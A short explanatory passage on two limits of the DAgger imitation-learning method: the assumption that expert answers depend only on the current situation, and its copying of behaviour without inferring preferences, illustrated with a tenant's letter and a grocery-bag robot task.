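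In DAgger, the program's earlier actions affect which questions the expert gets, but the expert's answer is assumed to depend only on the current situation, which is conditional independence again. The tenant typed "only the opening" because she had just asked for politeness. Someone with the same letter and no earlier request would type something else. If DAgger records only the letter, it has two different answers for the same situation and no way to tell which one applies. Adding the earlier messages to the recorded situation would solve this, but DAgger would then need examples of many more situations.

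DAgger also copies what people do without inferring what they want. In the grocery-bag task, it couldn't conclude that the person doesn't mind squeezing, because it doesn't estimate θ. It would learn to push one arm and then the other, squeezing the bag on the way. The person had to move the arms in turn because they could hold only one at a time, but the robot could move both together.
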